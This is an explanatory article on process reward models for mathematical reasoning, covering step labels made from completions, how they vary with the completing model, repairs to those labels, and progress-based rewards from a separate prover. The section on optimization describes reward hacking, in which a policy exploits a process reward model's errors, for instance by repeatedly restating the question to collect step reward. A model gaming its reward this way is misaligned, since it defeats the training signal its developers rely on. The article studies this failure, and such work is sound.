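# How automatically labeled process rewards depend on the model that produced them, and how they go stale

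## What is an automatically labeled process reward?

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. Most work on PRMs concerns mathematics, where a solution has many steps and one mistake can make the later steps wrong. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores only the complete solution. Developers use both to improve a language model's reasoning, either by having the reward model pick the best of several solutions or by using its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored high. The language model being guided or trained is called the policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for any rule that chooses the next action. Here, the action is the next step of the solution.

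The main difficulty in training a PRM is getting the labels. An ORM needs only one label per solution, which a program can produce by comparing the final answer with the known one. A PRM needs a label for every step, and an answer key doesn't provide those. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 of these labels in a dataset called PRM800K. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues (2023) introduced what became the common method for labeling steps automatically. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimated that potential by having a language model finish the solution from that step several times. An automatic label therefore depends on how often a particular model reaches the correct answer from a step, whereas a human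 label is a judgment of the step itself.

### Labeling a four-step solution

For example, suppose a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 45 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 9. How many bags does the baker fill? The reference answer is 3.

The first model, the generator, writes the solution. Suppose it writes four steps and makes a mistake in the third, where it subtracts 45 from 72 and gets 37. A second model, the completer, receives only the problem and step 1, and writes the rest itself. It does this K times, and the completions differ because it samples its words at random. Each completion is called a rollout. A short program checks every rollout's final answer against the reference answer. The completer next receives the problem with steps 1 and 2, and so on. The text it starts from, the problem plus the steps so far, is called the prefix.

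The counts below are invented, but K = 8 is realistic. *Math-Shepherd* uses that value, and *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps it.

| Prefix ends with | Correct out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 5 | | | |
| Step 1: 6 × 12 = 72 rolls | 7 | 0.875 | 1 | +0.25 |
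| Step 2: the baker sells 45 of the 72 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 | 0 |
| Step 3: 72 − 45 = 37 rolls remain | 1 | 0.125 | 1 | −0.75 |
| Step 4: 37 ÷ 9 is just over 4, so 4 bags | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |

After step 3, seven completions use the wrong 37 and one redoes the subtraction. Step 4 already contains the final answer, so there is nothing left to complete, and the checker marks that answer wrong.

Write $z_k = 1$ if the $k$-th completion reaches the reference answer and $z_k = 0$ if it does not. The soft label is the share of completions that succeed. The hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds:

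$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k, \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \max_{1 \le k \le K} z_k .$$

Step 3 has a low soft label, but one lucky completion gives it a hard label of 1, the same as the flawless step 1. The hard label also depends on the number of completions, $K$. If the completer succeeds from a step with probability $q$, the chance of a hard label of 1 is $1-(1-q)^K$. For $q = 0.125$, this is about 41% with four completions and 66% with eight. Even so, as Zhang and colleagues raised the cut-off from one success to as many as seven in eight, their PRMs got worse both at selecting solutions and at locating the first wrong step.

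The last stage is to train the PRM. It reads the problem and the steps up to step $t$, outputs a number $r_t$ between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it to reduce the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \big( y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t) \big),$$

where $y_t$ is the soft or the hard label. With soft labels, the expected loss on a prefix is smallest when $r_t$ equals the completer's true success rate there. The PRM has to predict that rate from the text alone. Once trained it needs neither completions nor a reference answer, so it can score steps on problems that nobody has solved yet.

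This method takes a lot of computation, since every step of every solution needs K completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation with a binary search for the first error. The algorithm splits a wrong solution in the middle and runs completions from that point. If any completion reaches the right answer, it searches the second half for the error, and otherwise the first. The number of prefixes to test grows with the logarithm of the solution's length, and the method produced over 1.5 million step labels. The search assumes that a prefix is correct if any completion from it succeeds. In the baker's solution, one completion repaired the error in step 3, so the search would accept that step and label step 4 as the first error.

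### Value and progress

Reinforcement learning already had names for the quantities in the table. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, treat the prefix as a state and the next step as an action. Let $s_h$ be the prefix before step $a_h$, and let $\mu$ be the completer. The step value $Q^\mu(s_h, a_h)$ is the probability that $\mu$ reaches the correct answer after step $a_h$. The soft label estimates exactly this. The prefix value $V^\mu(s_h)$ is the probability that $\mu$ succeeds from the prefix before anyone has chosen the next step, which is the average of Q over the steps that $\mu$ might take. Progress, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls the advantage, is the difference:

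$$A^\mu(s_h, a_h) = Q^\mu(s_h, a_h) - V^\mu(s_h).$$

Adding a step to a prefix produces exactly one new prefix, so the value of a prefix is the Q-value of the step that completed it. Progress is therefore the change from one soft label to the next. For step 1, progress is measured from the problem alone, from which five of eight completions succeed.

Value and progress can rank steps quite differently. Step 2 of the baker's solution only repeats a fact from the problem, so its progress is zero, but its Q is 0.875 because step 1 had already put the solution in a good position. Progress is also noisier than value, because it is the difference between two labels. With eight completions per label and a true success rate of one half, the standard deviation is about 0.18 for a soft label and 0.25 for the difference between two. Setlur and colleagues call the completer the prover, and argue that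 it should be a different model from the policy.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a PRM is best-of-N selection, in which the policy generates N complete solutions and the PRM selects the one with the highest score. This requires combining each solution's step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, and *Math-Shepherd* takes the lowest. Zhang and colleagues object to both methods for PRMs trained on labels from completions. Each step score from such a PRM already predicts the final result, so multiplying the scores counts the same doubt several times. If the steps of a correct solution score 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, the last score is 1.0 but the product is 0.38. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score alone worked better for these PRMs.

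In an early test, the *Math-Shepherd* PRM chose among 256 candidate solutions per problem from DeepSeek-67B and reached 93.3% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, compared with 92.6% for an ORM and 88.2% for a majority vote over the answers. Automatically labeled PRMs have not always beaten majority voting. When Zhang and colleagues chose among eight solutions from the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, their first PRMs trained on completion labels averaged 65.5% with hard labels and 64.4% with soft ones over seven benchmarks, while majority voting averaged 66.2%.

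Beam search uses the PRM earlier, while the policy is still writing. In each round, the policy samples C possible next steps from each of B prefixes, the PRM scores all B × C results, and the search keeps the best B for the next round. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also describes a variant called lookahead search, in which the policy writes a few steps further before the PRM scores, and the search uses that later score for the current step.

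In reinforcement learning, the scores change the policy itself. The policy writes a solution, the PRM scores its steps, and an update makes well-scored steps more likely. *Math-Shepherd* gives a reward at the end of every step, using a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% for PPO with an ORM. Other schemes also include the final answer in the reward. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes one that rewards the solution as a whole, using a weighted sum of the average step score and the correctness of the answer.

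### Three problems that look alike

A single project can use a different model in each role. In *Math-Shepherd*, models with 7 and 13 billion parameters generated the solutions, and LLemma-7B completed prefixes of them. A PRM built on Mistral-7B learned from the resulting labels and then supervised the training of both LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B. When a PRM rewards the wrong steps, the cause may be what its labels mean, which prefixes it learned from, or how the policy is optimized against it. Papers often don't distinguish these causes.

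What a label means depends on the completer. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a PRM trained on completions estimates the completer's potential to reach the right answer rather than the correctness of the step. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) see this as a conflict of principle, since whether a step is correct should not depend on which model continues from it. The 0.125 for step 3 remains a fair estimate of what that completer could do, however much the policy changes. It goes stale only if it is read as the current policy's chance of success. If the completer was a copy of the policy, that reading is accurate at the start of training and becomes less accurate as the policy learns, say, to catch its own subtraction errors.

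The generator determines which prefixes the PRM sees in training. Another model may lay out its solutions differently or make other mistakes, so the PRM has to judge text unlike its training data, a problem called distribution shift. *Math-Shepherd* gives this as one reason that a PRM trained on human labels did worse than one trained on automatic labels. GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, the human-labeled dataset, while fine-tuned LLaMA models wrote the ones being tested. But the automatic dataset was also four times larger, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. If the policy and the generator are different models, the shift can exist from the start, even if the policy never changes. Reinforcement learning can also cause a shift where there was none, because every update changes what the policy writes.

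Finally, optimizing for a PRM's scores magnifies its errors, because every learned scorer overrates some steps and a search for high scores will find those steps more often than chance would. A mild form of this can occur without any change in the policy. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), beam search with a poor scorer, the model's own estimate of how likely its text was, lost 5.4 points for a Llama model and 3.9 for a Mistral model when the beam widened to four. The same search with a PRM gained between 3.4 and 8.9 points across three models, so the damage depends on how noisy the scorer is. The problem is more serious in training, because the policy retains whatever raised its score. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy can raise its reward through generic patterns that the PRM prefers, with no gain in correctness. This is reward hacking, and in training it depends on the policy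 changing, since that is how the policy learns to exploit the PRM's errors.

Reward hacking and distribution shift reinforce each other. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write that strong optimization pushes the policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered, where its scores stop tracking quality. But a policy can also exploit a reward on inputs that the training data covered well. Step 2 of the baker's solution earns 0.875 for repeating the question, and a policy could collect that reward repeatedly. Setlur and colleagues saw something very similar when policies they trained on Q-values from strong provers ended up only rephrasing the question. Such training would go wrong even if the labels were accurate and the prefixes ordinary.

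It is hard to identify the cause from results alone. Before reinforcement learning, the *Math-Shepherd* PRM was better than majority voting at choosing among Mistral-7B's solutions to 500 competition problems, with 37.3% accuracy against 35.1%. After PPO it was worse, with 41.1% against 42.3%. The paper attributes this to the initial reward model no longer being sufficient for the more powerful policy. That could mean that the labels understated what the improved policy could do, that the policy now wrote prefixes unlike those the PRM was trained on, or that PPO had taught it to produce steps that the PRM overrated. The first would call for a new completer, the second for new solutions to label, and the third for less optimization against the PRM's score.

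## Why does the same step get different labels from different models?

A label made from completions measures how well one particular model, the completer, can continue from a step. If a developer changes only the completer, the same step can go from a good label to a bad one.

### Two steps and two completers

Suppose two steps come from solutions to a hard problem. One is sound but leaves difficult work to do, and the other contains an error. A weak completer reaches the right answer 10% of the time after the sound step and 5% of the time after the flawed one. A strong completer succeeds 90% of the time after the sound step and 60% of the time after the flawed one, because it often corrects the error. With these invented rates and eight completions, the formula for hard labels given earlier gives the following chances of a good label.

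| | Weak completer: success rate | Weak completer: chance of a good label | Strong completer: success rate | Strong completer: chance of a good label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound step | 10% | 0.57 | 90% | 1.000 |
| Flawed step | 5% | 0.34 | 60% | 0.999 |

The weak completer labels the sound step bad 43% of the time, and the strong completer labels the flawed step good almost every time. If half of all steps were sound, the weak completer's labels would be right 62% of the time. The strong completer's would be right 50% of the time, which is no better than labeling every step good.

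Running more completions mostly trades false negatives for false positives. With 32 completions per step, the weak completer gives the sound step a good label 97% of the time, but the flawed step now gets one 81% of the time. Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues saw signs of this in *Math-Shepherd*, where they labeled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four completions per step, hard labels from LLaMA2-70B matched theirs on 86% of the steps. Agreement fell as they added more completions, which they attributed to false positives.

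The strong completer's success rates differ between the two steps, but the hard label discards that difference. Suppose a good label required seven successes out of eight. The strong completer would then label the sound step good 81% of the time and the flawed step good 11% of the time. The weak completer would almost never label either step good. No single cut-off suits both completers. A training set contains problems of every difficulty, so even one completer will be strong on some of them and weak on others. This may partly explain why stricter cut-offs made the PRMs of Zhang and colleagues worse.

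*SCAN* supports that last point by comparing labels from four completers with ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. It also measures how often each completer solves each question from scratch. Labels that put the first error too early were concentrated on questions the completer rarely solved. Labels that put it too late were concentrated on questions the completer usually solved for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, but were spread more evenly for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. So completers differ in which questions they mislabel as well as in how often they mislabel them.

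*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example in which a weak and a strong completer reached different answers from the same flawed step. The problem asks for the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The partial solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10 and concludes that $x+y=13$ and $x-y=10$. The weak completer solved these equations, got fractions and gave a wrong answer, so its label correctly marked the step as an error. The strong completer worked out that $x$ and $y$ would not be whole numbers, went back to the factoring, found 19 × 7 and reached the correct answer, 205, so its label marked the flawed step as correct.

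### Do larger completers give better labels?

Xie and colleagues tested seven Qwen completers on steps from PRM800K, which have human labels. The first column of figures gives the F1 of each completer's hard labels. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is higher when the labels agree more closely with the human ones. The other two columns give F1 after a second language model, the judge, removes misleading successes.

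| Completer | Original labels | Repaired, 7B judge | Repaired, 14B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.698 | 0.731 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.650 | 0.717 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.674 | 0.726 | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.671 | 0.729 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.521 | 0.685 | 0.709 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.551 | 0.687 | 0.677 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.549 | 0.680 | 0.634 |

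A model's size seems to matter less for label quality than the kind of model it is. The smallest model gave the best original labels, and a general-purpose model more than twenty times its size did far worse. All four mathematics models beat all three general-purpose ones, whose F1 barely changed between 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Two other studies found that larger completers do better. In one of them, *Math-Shepherd*, labels from larger completers came closer to human labels. It also found that a completer did much worse when its training data left out the questions it had to label, so familiarity with the problems mattered too. Extra ability would have helped these 2023 models if their labels went wrong mainly because they couldn't finish a sound solution.

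The result in *Athena* is harder to reconcile with the table, because it also comes from PRM800K. Wang and colleagues took steps from 50 problems and made hard labels from eight completions. Accuracy was 78.2% with Mistral-7B-Instruct and 80.1% with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, compared with 83.4% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 84.7% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. But a model can score high accuracy on this dataset without catching bad steps. By their count, 76% of the labels in PRM800K are good, 12% neutral and 12% bad, so calling every step good would score between 76% and 88%, depending on how neutral steps are treated. A strong completer that labels flawed steps as good can therefore look accurate on such data, and the two findings may not conflict.

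Models that reason at length and check their own work are a more extreme case. When Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as a completer, more than 98% of steps were labeled correct. The model has only seven billion parameters, so the cause is its habit of rechecking earlier steps, not its size. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) also warns that reflection and error correction later in a solution can make a wrong step look right. Developers increasingly want to train and judge models of this kind, which provide almost no negative labels when used as completers.

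### Repairing the labels

The repair in the table deals with successes that came from correcting the step. Xie and colleagues give the judge the problem, the earlier steps, the step in question and a completion that reached the right answer. The judge decides whether the completion fixed a flaw that this step introduced. If it did, the completion counts as a failure for that step, but if it only corrected an unrelated slip, it still counts as a success. After these checks, Xie and colleagues recompute the hard label.

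In the baker's solution, a competent judge would reject the one completion that redid the subtraction in step 3, and the step's hard label would fall from 1 to 0. The labels for the first two steps would not change, because those steps contain no errors to correct.

This repair raised F1 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 0.521 to 0.685 with the 7B judge. The gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was only 0.033, which suggests that its successes came from correcting the step much less often than those of the general-purpose completers. Discarding successes can only turn good labels into bad ones, so all of the improvement must come from flawed steps that had been labeled good. For the same reason, the repair can't fix the label of a sound step that the completer failed to finish.

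The second repair is meant for those steps, and it takes place while the PRM is being trained. Xie and colleagues first train a PRM on the repaired labels and have it score every step in its own training set. Let $\tilde y_t$ be the current label of step $t$, $r_t$ the PRM's score and $\delta$ a threshold. The new label is

$$\tilde y_t^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } |r_t - \tilde y_t| > \delta,\\ \tilde y_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

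They then train the PRM again on the new labels, and run this cycle three times with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose a sound step has a label of 0 because all eight completions failed. If the PRM was trained on many similar steps with high labels, it may score this one 0.8, and the label becomes 0.8 because the gap exceeds the threshold. As the threshold shrinks, the PRM's scores replace more of the original labels. By the last round, a label of 1 is kept only if the PRM scores the step at 0.9 or higher.

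Xie and colleagues tested the resulting PRMs on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its F1 is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones. A PRM trained on the original labels averaged an F1 of 30.4. The first repair raised this to 44.3 and the second to 57.4. In one example, a solution treated 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on the original labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, and the final PRM gave it 35.8.

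The gains in choosing answers were smaller. With eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, best-of-N accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.7% after the first repair and to 75.9% after the second. Majority voting, which uses no reward model, reached 75.8%.

The repaired labels still depend on the completer, but less than the original labels do. The F1 gap between the best and worst completers was 0.177 for the original labels, 0.051 after repair with the 7B judge, and 0.098 after repair with the 14B judge. The 14B judge helped with completions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but on completions from the 32B model its F1 was 0.634, compared with 0.680 for the 7B judge. The repaired labels therefore also depend on the judge, and using a larger judge or completer doesn't reliably improve them.

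The second repair assumes that when the PRM and a label strongly disagree, the label is more likely to be wrong. Xie and colleagues justify this by saying that little noise remains after the first repair. Yet for the completer and judge that produced their training data (Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), the repaired labels matched the human ones on only 69% of the PRM800K steps. The method can correct scattered mistakes, because the PRM learns the general pattern and disagrees with labels that don't fit it. If a completer makes the same mistake every time, the PRM will learn that mistake too and won't disagree with the wrong labels. The ProcessBench results can't show how serious this problem is, because they come from one completer and one judge. Xie and colleagues also didn't use the PRMs in reinforcement learning.

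*SCAN* tries to remove the completer's influence without a judge by dividing the soft label by the completer's success rate on the question from scratch and capping the result at 1. Suppose that each of the two invented completers solves the problem from scratch as often as it succeeds after the sound step, 10% of the time for the weak one and 90% for the strong one. The sound step then gets an adjusted label of 1 from both. The flawed step's label rises from 0.05 to 0.5 with the weak completer and from 0.60 to 0.67 with the strong one, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.55 to about 0.17. The remaining gap reflects how well each model recovers from a mistake, which dividing by overall ability doesn't remove.

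*SCAN* combines this adjustment with other measures, including dropping questions that the completer rarely solves. The share of wrongly labeled samples fell from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The cleaning therefore reversed which model mislabeled more samples, from Llama to Qwen.

*Athena* instead keeps only the steps that a weak and a strong completer label the same way. Wang and colleagues found that 94% to 95% of the labels it kept were correct, compared with 82.3% when both completers were weak and 85.6% when both were strong. This makes sense if the weak model usually errs by failing after sound steps and the strong model by succeeding after flawed ones, because they will then seldom both mislabel the same step.

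But the filter works only if the strong completer still fails after some errors, and the one in the invented example almost never does. If sound and flawed steps were equally common, nearly all the labels that passed the filter would mark a step as good, and 37% of them would be wrong. A reasoning model that marks 98% of steps as correct would cause the same problem.

### Correct, or likely to succeed?

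All these repairs treat the human label as the truth and the completer's influence as an error, which fits Xie and colleagues' principle that correctness shouldn't vary with the policy. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish a PRM, which evaluates whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts future success. On this view, a PRM trained on completions is actually a value model.

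Other researchers want a step's label to predict whether the solution will reach a correct answer. *Math-Shepherd* defines a good step by its potential to do so, because it takes the purpose of reasoning to be reaching a well-founded result. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) also defines a step's quality as the probability of a correct final answer given the prefix. A score for the whole prefix suits search, where the PRM has to score a partial solution before anyone knows how it will continue.

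Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) make the fullest case for this target in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*. They argue that a search should prefer partial solutions that are likely to end well, and that checking each step for errors isn't enough. In the Game of 24, one of their test tasks, the player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 4, 10 and 10, the solution is (10 × 10 − 4) ÷ 4. A player who starts with 10 − 10 = 0 has made no arithmetic mistake, but can't make 24 from the remaining 4, 4 and 0. A labeler checking only for errors would accept this step, but one estimating the chance of success would give it 0 whichever competent model served as completer.

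Yu and colleagues train a value model without generating separate completions for each step. They sample many solutions and label every prefix of a solution 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, then train the model to minimize the squared error. The prediction that minimizes this error for a prefix is the average of its labels, which is the share of sampled solutions through that prefix that ended correctly. The model therefore learns the success rate of the generator that wrote the solutions. Guiding a search with this model solved 78.7% of Game of 24 problems, compared with 11% for the generator alone when it always chose its most likely continuation.

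An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much the evaluation of a PRM depends on the choice of target. They labeled the same 860,000 solutions twice, first with completions and then by asking a 72B judge whether each step was correct, and trained a PRM on each set of labels. They trained a third PRM on the human labels in PRM800K.

| Source of the labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
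|---|---|---|
| Completions | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The order reverses between the two tests. ProcessBench measures whether a PRM can find the first error, which suits labels for correctness. Best-of-N measures whether it can pick a solution with the right answer, which suits labels for success, although the differences there are only about a point. Zhang and colleagues regard the best-of-N scores as inflated, because a PRM can score well by accepting solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. That objection is fair if the aim is to check the reasoning, but it carries less weight if the user only wants the answer.

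Some papers distinguish between whether a step is correct and how likely the solution is to succeed after it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature labels steps in both ways, and it adopts correctness. It records only the position of the first error, since it can be unclear what it means for a later step to be correct. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that correctness and expected success could be orthogonal, meaning that one may carry no information about the other. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) trains one model to predict both the correctness of the steps so far and the probability of success, and weights the two losses against each other.

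The completer still matters when the label is meant to predict success. In the invented example, 60% is an accurate estimate of the strong completer's chance of success after the flawed step, but the weak model's chance is 5%. If the weak model has to continue, a search that relies on the 60% will keep a prefix it should have dropped. A label that predicts success is therefore useful only if it comes from the right completer, which need not be the policy itself, since Setlur and colleagues argue for a different model. If the label is meant to measure correctness instead, the completer's influence is an error to remove.

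## Whose chance of success should a step reward measure?

The policy itself is an obvious choice of completer, since the developer wants to raise the policy's chance of success. Setlur and colleagues instead reward each step for its progress under a different model, the prover. They call a model trained to predict this progress a process advantage verifier (PAV). They think it is useful for the reward to depend on another model, as long as that model suits the policy.

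### Why the policy's own progress adds nothing

Write $\pi$ for the policy and $\mu$ for the prover. Setlur and colleagues score each step with what they call the effective reward:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\, A^\mu(s,a).$$

$Q^\pi$ is the policy's own chance of success after the step. Ordinary training on final answers already uses this term, because whether a sampled solution succeeds is a noisy estimate of it. $A^\mu$ is the step's progress under the prover, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

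The standard policy gradient multiplies each step's reward by $\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the direction that makes the step more likely, and averages over the steps the policy might take. Any amount $b(s)$ that is the same for every next step drops out of this average, because the probabilities of the next steps always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,b(s)\big] = b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

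If the prover is the policy itself, the effective reward equals $(1+\alpha)\,Q^\pi(s,a) - \alpha V^\pi(s)$. The last term depends only on the prefix, so it drops out, leaving the ordinary update multiplied by $1+\alpha$. Raising the learning rate would have the same effect.

This argument concerns the average update. An accurate estimate of each step's progress can still make the updates less noisy, because a sampled solution provides only one success or failure for all of its steps. Setlur and colleagues treat VinePPO, a 2024 method that estimates progress with fresh completions from the current policy, as the special case in which the prover and the policy are the same. They expect it to gain less than a method with a well-chosen prover.

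### Provers that are too weak or too strong

A different prover doesn't automatically help. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with the equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. One possible first step is to double the first equation and subtract the second, which gives x = 1. Another is to conclude, wrongly, that 10x + 9y = 25. A very weak prover fails after either step and a very strong one succeeds after either, so their chances of success barely change and both steps get progress near zero. Only a prover of middling ability gives the two steps clearly different rewards, because it finishes the sound solution but builds on the wrong equation and answers x = 3, y = −1.

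The reasoning models of the previous section recover from almost any mistake, so they would make poor provers if they could continue freely. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a variant that measures progress over whole attempts at a problem instead of single steps. Its prover can be the policy itself, but the policy must stop thinking and answer from what it has written so far.

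Setlur and colleagues state two conditions for a good prover, which they call complementary to the policy. Its progress must differ between the steps that the policy actually takes, and it must not rank those steps too differently from the policy. Their theorem gives a lower bound on how much the policy's average success rate rises after one update with a small learning rate $\eta$:

$$\text{improvement} \;\ge\; C\eta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_s\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_s\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

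The variance measures how well the prover distinguishes between the steps. The product is positive when the prover and the policy agree on which steps are good and negative when they disagree. The theorem assumes exact values for every step and an idealized update that adjusts the probability of every possible step.

The constant $C$ can't be the same for all problems. If a policy succeeds once in a million attempts, a small update can add only a small fraction of that rate, however much the prover's progress varies. Expanding the same update to first order, with $\alpha = 1$, gives an improvement of about

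$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big(A^\pi\big) + \mathrm{Cov}\big(A^\pi, A^\mu\big)\Big],$$

averaged over the prefixes the policy visits. The covariance is the product of the two models' spreads and the correlation between them. So the prover's spread helps only if its ranking agrees with the policy's, and a prover with a wide spread and the opposite ranking can make the policy worse.

Setlur and colleagues tested the idea on a toy task with exact values. A small network wrote ten symbols and earned a reward only if they contained the whole of a hidden five-symbol sequence. A single number set the prover's strength, and the policy started from examples written at strength 5. With a prover of strength 10, the policy reached 100% accuracy in under 1,000 iterations, while training on the outcome alone took more than 10,000. Only provers with strengths between 8 and 15 helped. Weaker and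 stronger ones gave progress near zero from most prefixes.

### The best-of-K prover

A simple way to get a stronger prover is to give the policy several attempts. The best-of-K prover samples K completions and succeeds if at least one is correct, assuming that something can reliably pick out the correct one. If the policy succeeds after a step with probability $Q$, all K attempts fail with probability $(1-Q)^K$, so the prover's step value is

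$$Q^{\text{best-of-}K} = 1-(1-Q)^K .$$

Suppose two possible next steps have $Q = 0.2$ and $Q = 0.1$. Both start from the same prefix, so their progress differs by the same amount as their step values. The last column gives the gap for an easier pair of steps, with $Q = 0.8$ and $Q = 0.7$.

| K | Value of the step with Q = 0.2 | Value of the step with Q = 0.1 | Gap | Gap for Q = 0.8 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
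| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.26 | below 0.001 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.16 | below 0.001 |
| 32 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

For the harder pair, four attempts increase the gap about two and a half times, and 32 attempts nearly eliminate it. A best-of-K prover always ranks two steps in the same order as the policy does and changes only the gap between them. With K = 4, small gaps grow when $Q$ is below about 0.37 and shrink when it is above. The prover therefore gives more weight to prefixes where the policy usually fails. It can't help where the policy never succeeds, since a $Q$ of zero stays zero for every K.

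### The Gemma experiments

Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, and used them as policies and provers. For their PAVs, they trained a 9B model to predict step values, then calculated progress by subtracting the prediction for one prefix from the prediction for the next. They trained it on more than 300,000 labeled prefixes per model, with 20 completions for each prefix. For a best-of-K prover, they put the predicted $Q$ into the formula above, which requires no extra completions.

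They first used the effective reward to guide beam search. Here even the policy's own progress can matter, because a search compares steps from different prefixes. In one of their examples, the policy's chance of success is 0.60 from one prefix and 0.30 from another. The best next steps from the first prefix have $Q$ of 0.70 and 0.55, and the best from the second has 0.50. A search that keeps the two steps with the highest $Q$ drops the second prefix, even though its step made progress of +0.20 and the 0.55 step made progress of −0.05. Adding half of each step's progress to its $Q$ changes the scores to 0.75, 0.525 and 0.60, so the search keeps one step from each prefix.

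With best-of-4 provers, beam search was 8 to 10 points more accurate than best-of-N selection with an ORM, but that comparison changes both the search method and the reward. When the same beam search was run on the 9B policy with each reward, the PAV was about eight times as compute-efficient as $Q^\pi$ alone.

Setlur and colleagues compared best-of-K provers for the 2B policy, with K from 2 to 32, and best-of-4 worked best at every beam size. They then tried best-of-4 provers built from other models. The 9B prover was best for the 2B policy and the 27B prover was best for the 9B policy, but for the 27B policy, the 9B prover beat the 27B one. That last result fits their theory, since four attempts by a 27B model will often succeed whatever step came before.

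They also trained the 2B and 9B policies by reinforcement learning, with $\alpha$ set to 5.0 and 3.0 respectively. The comparison runs used only the outcome reward.

| | 2B policy | 9B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after training with a PAV, three runs | 25.7–25.9% | 55.6–55.9% |
| Gain over the policy before reinforcement learning | 11 points | 15 points |
| Gain over training on the outcome alone | 7 points | 6 points |
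| Sample efficiency compared with the outcome alone | 6 times | 5 times |

Setlur and colleagues attribute the gains to better exploration. Training on outcomes makes every step of a failed solution less likely, while the effective reward can still reinforce a step that made progress before the solution went wrong. In support of this, the 2B policy trained with a PAV was also more likely to produce at least one correct answer in up to 128 attempts. The policy trained on outcomes alone did worse than the original fine-tuned model when both had 64 or more attempts, perhaps because its solutions had become too similar.

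The provers in these runs were the fine-tuned 2B and 9B models from before reinforcement learning, and the 2B model was the better prover for both policies. The 2B policy therefore learned most from progress measured under an earlier version of itself. Progress under the current policy would add nothing to the average update, but progress under an old copy is a different quantity, and the difference grows as training continues. Setlur and colleagues didn't compare against a PAV for the current policy, so some of the gain may have come from less noisy updates, which such a PAV could also provide.

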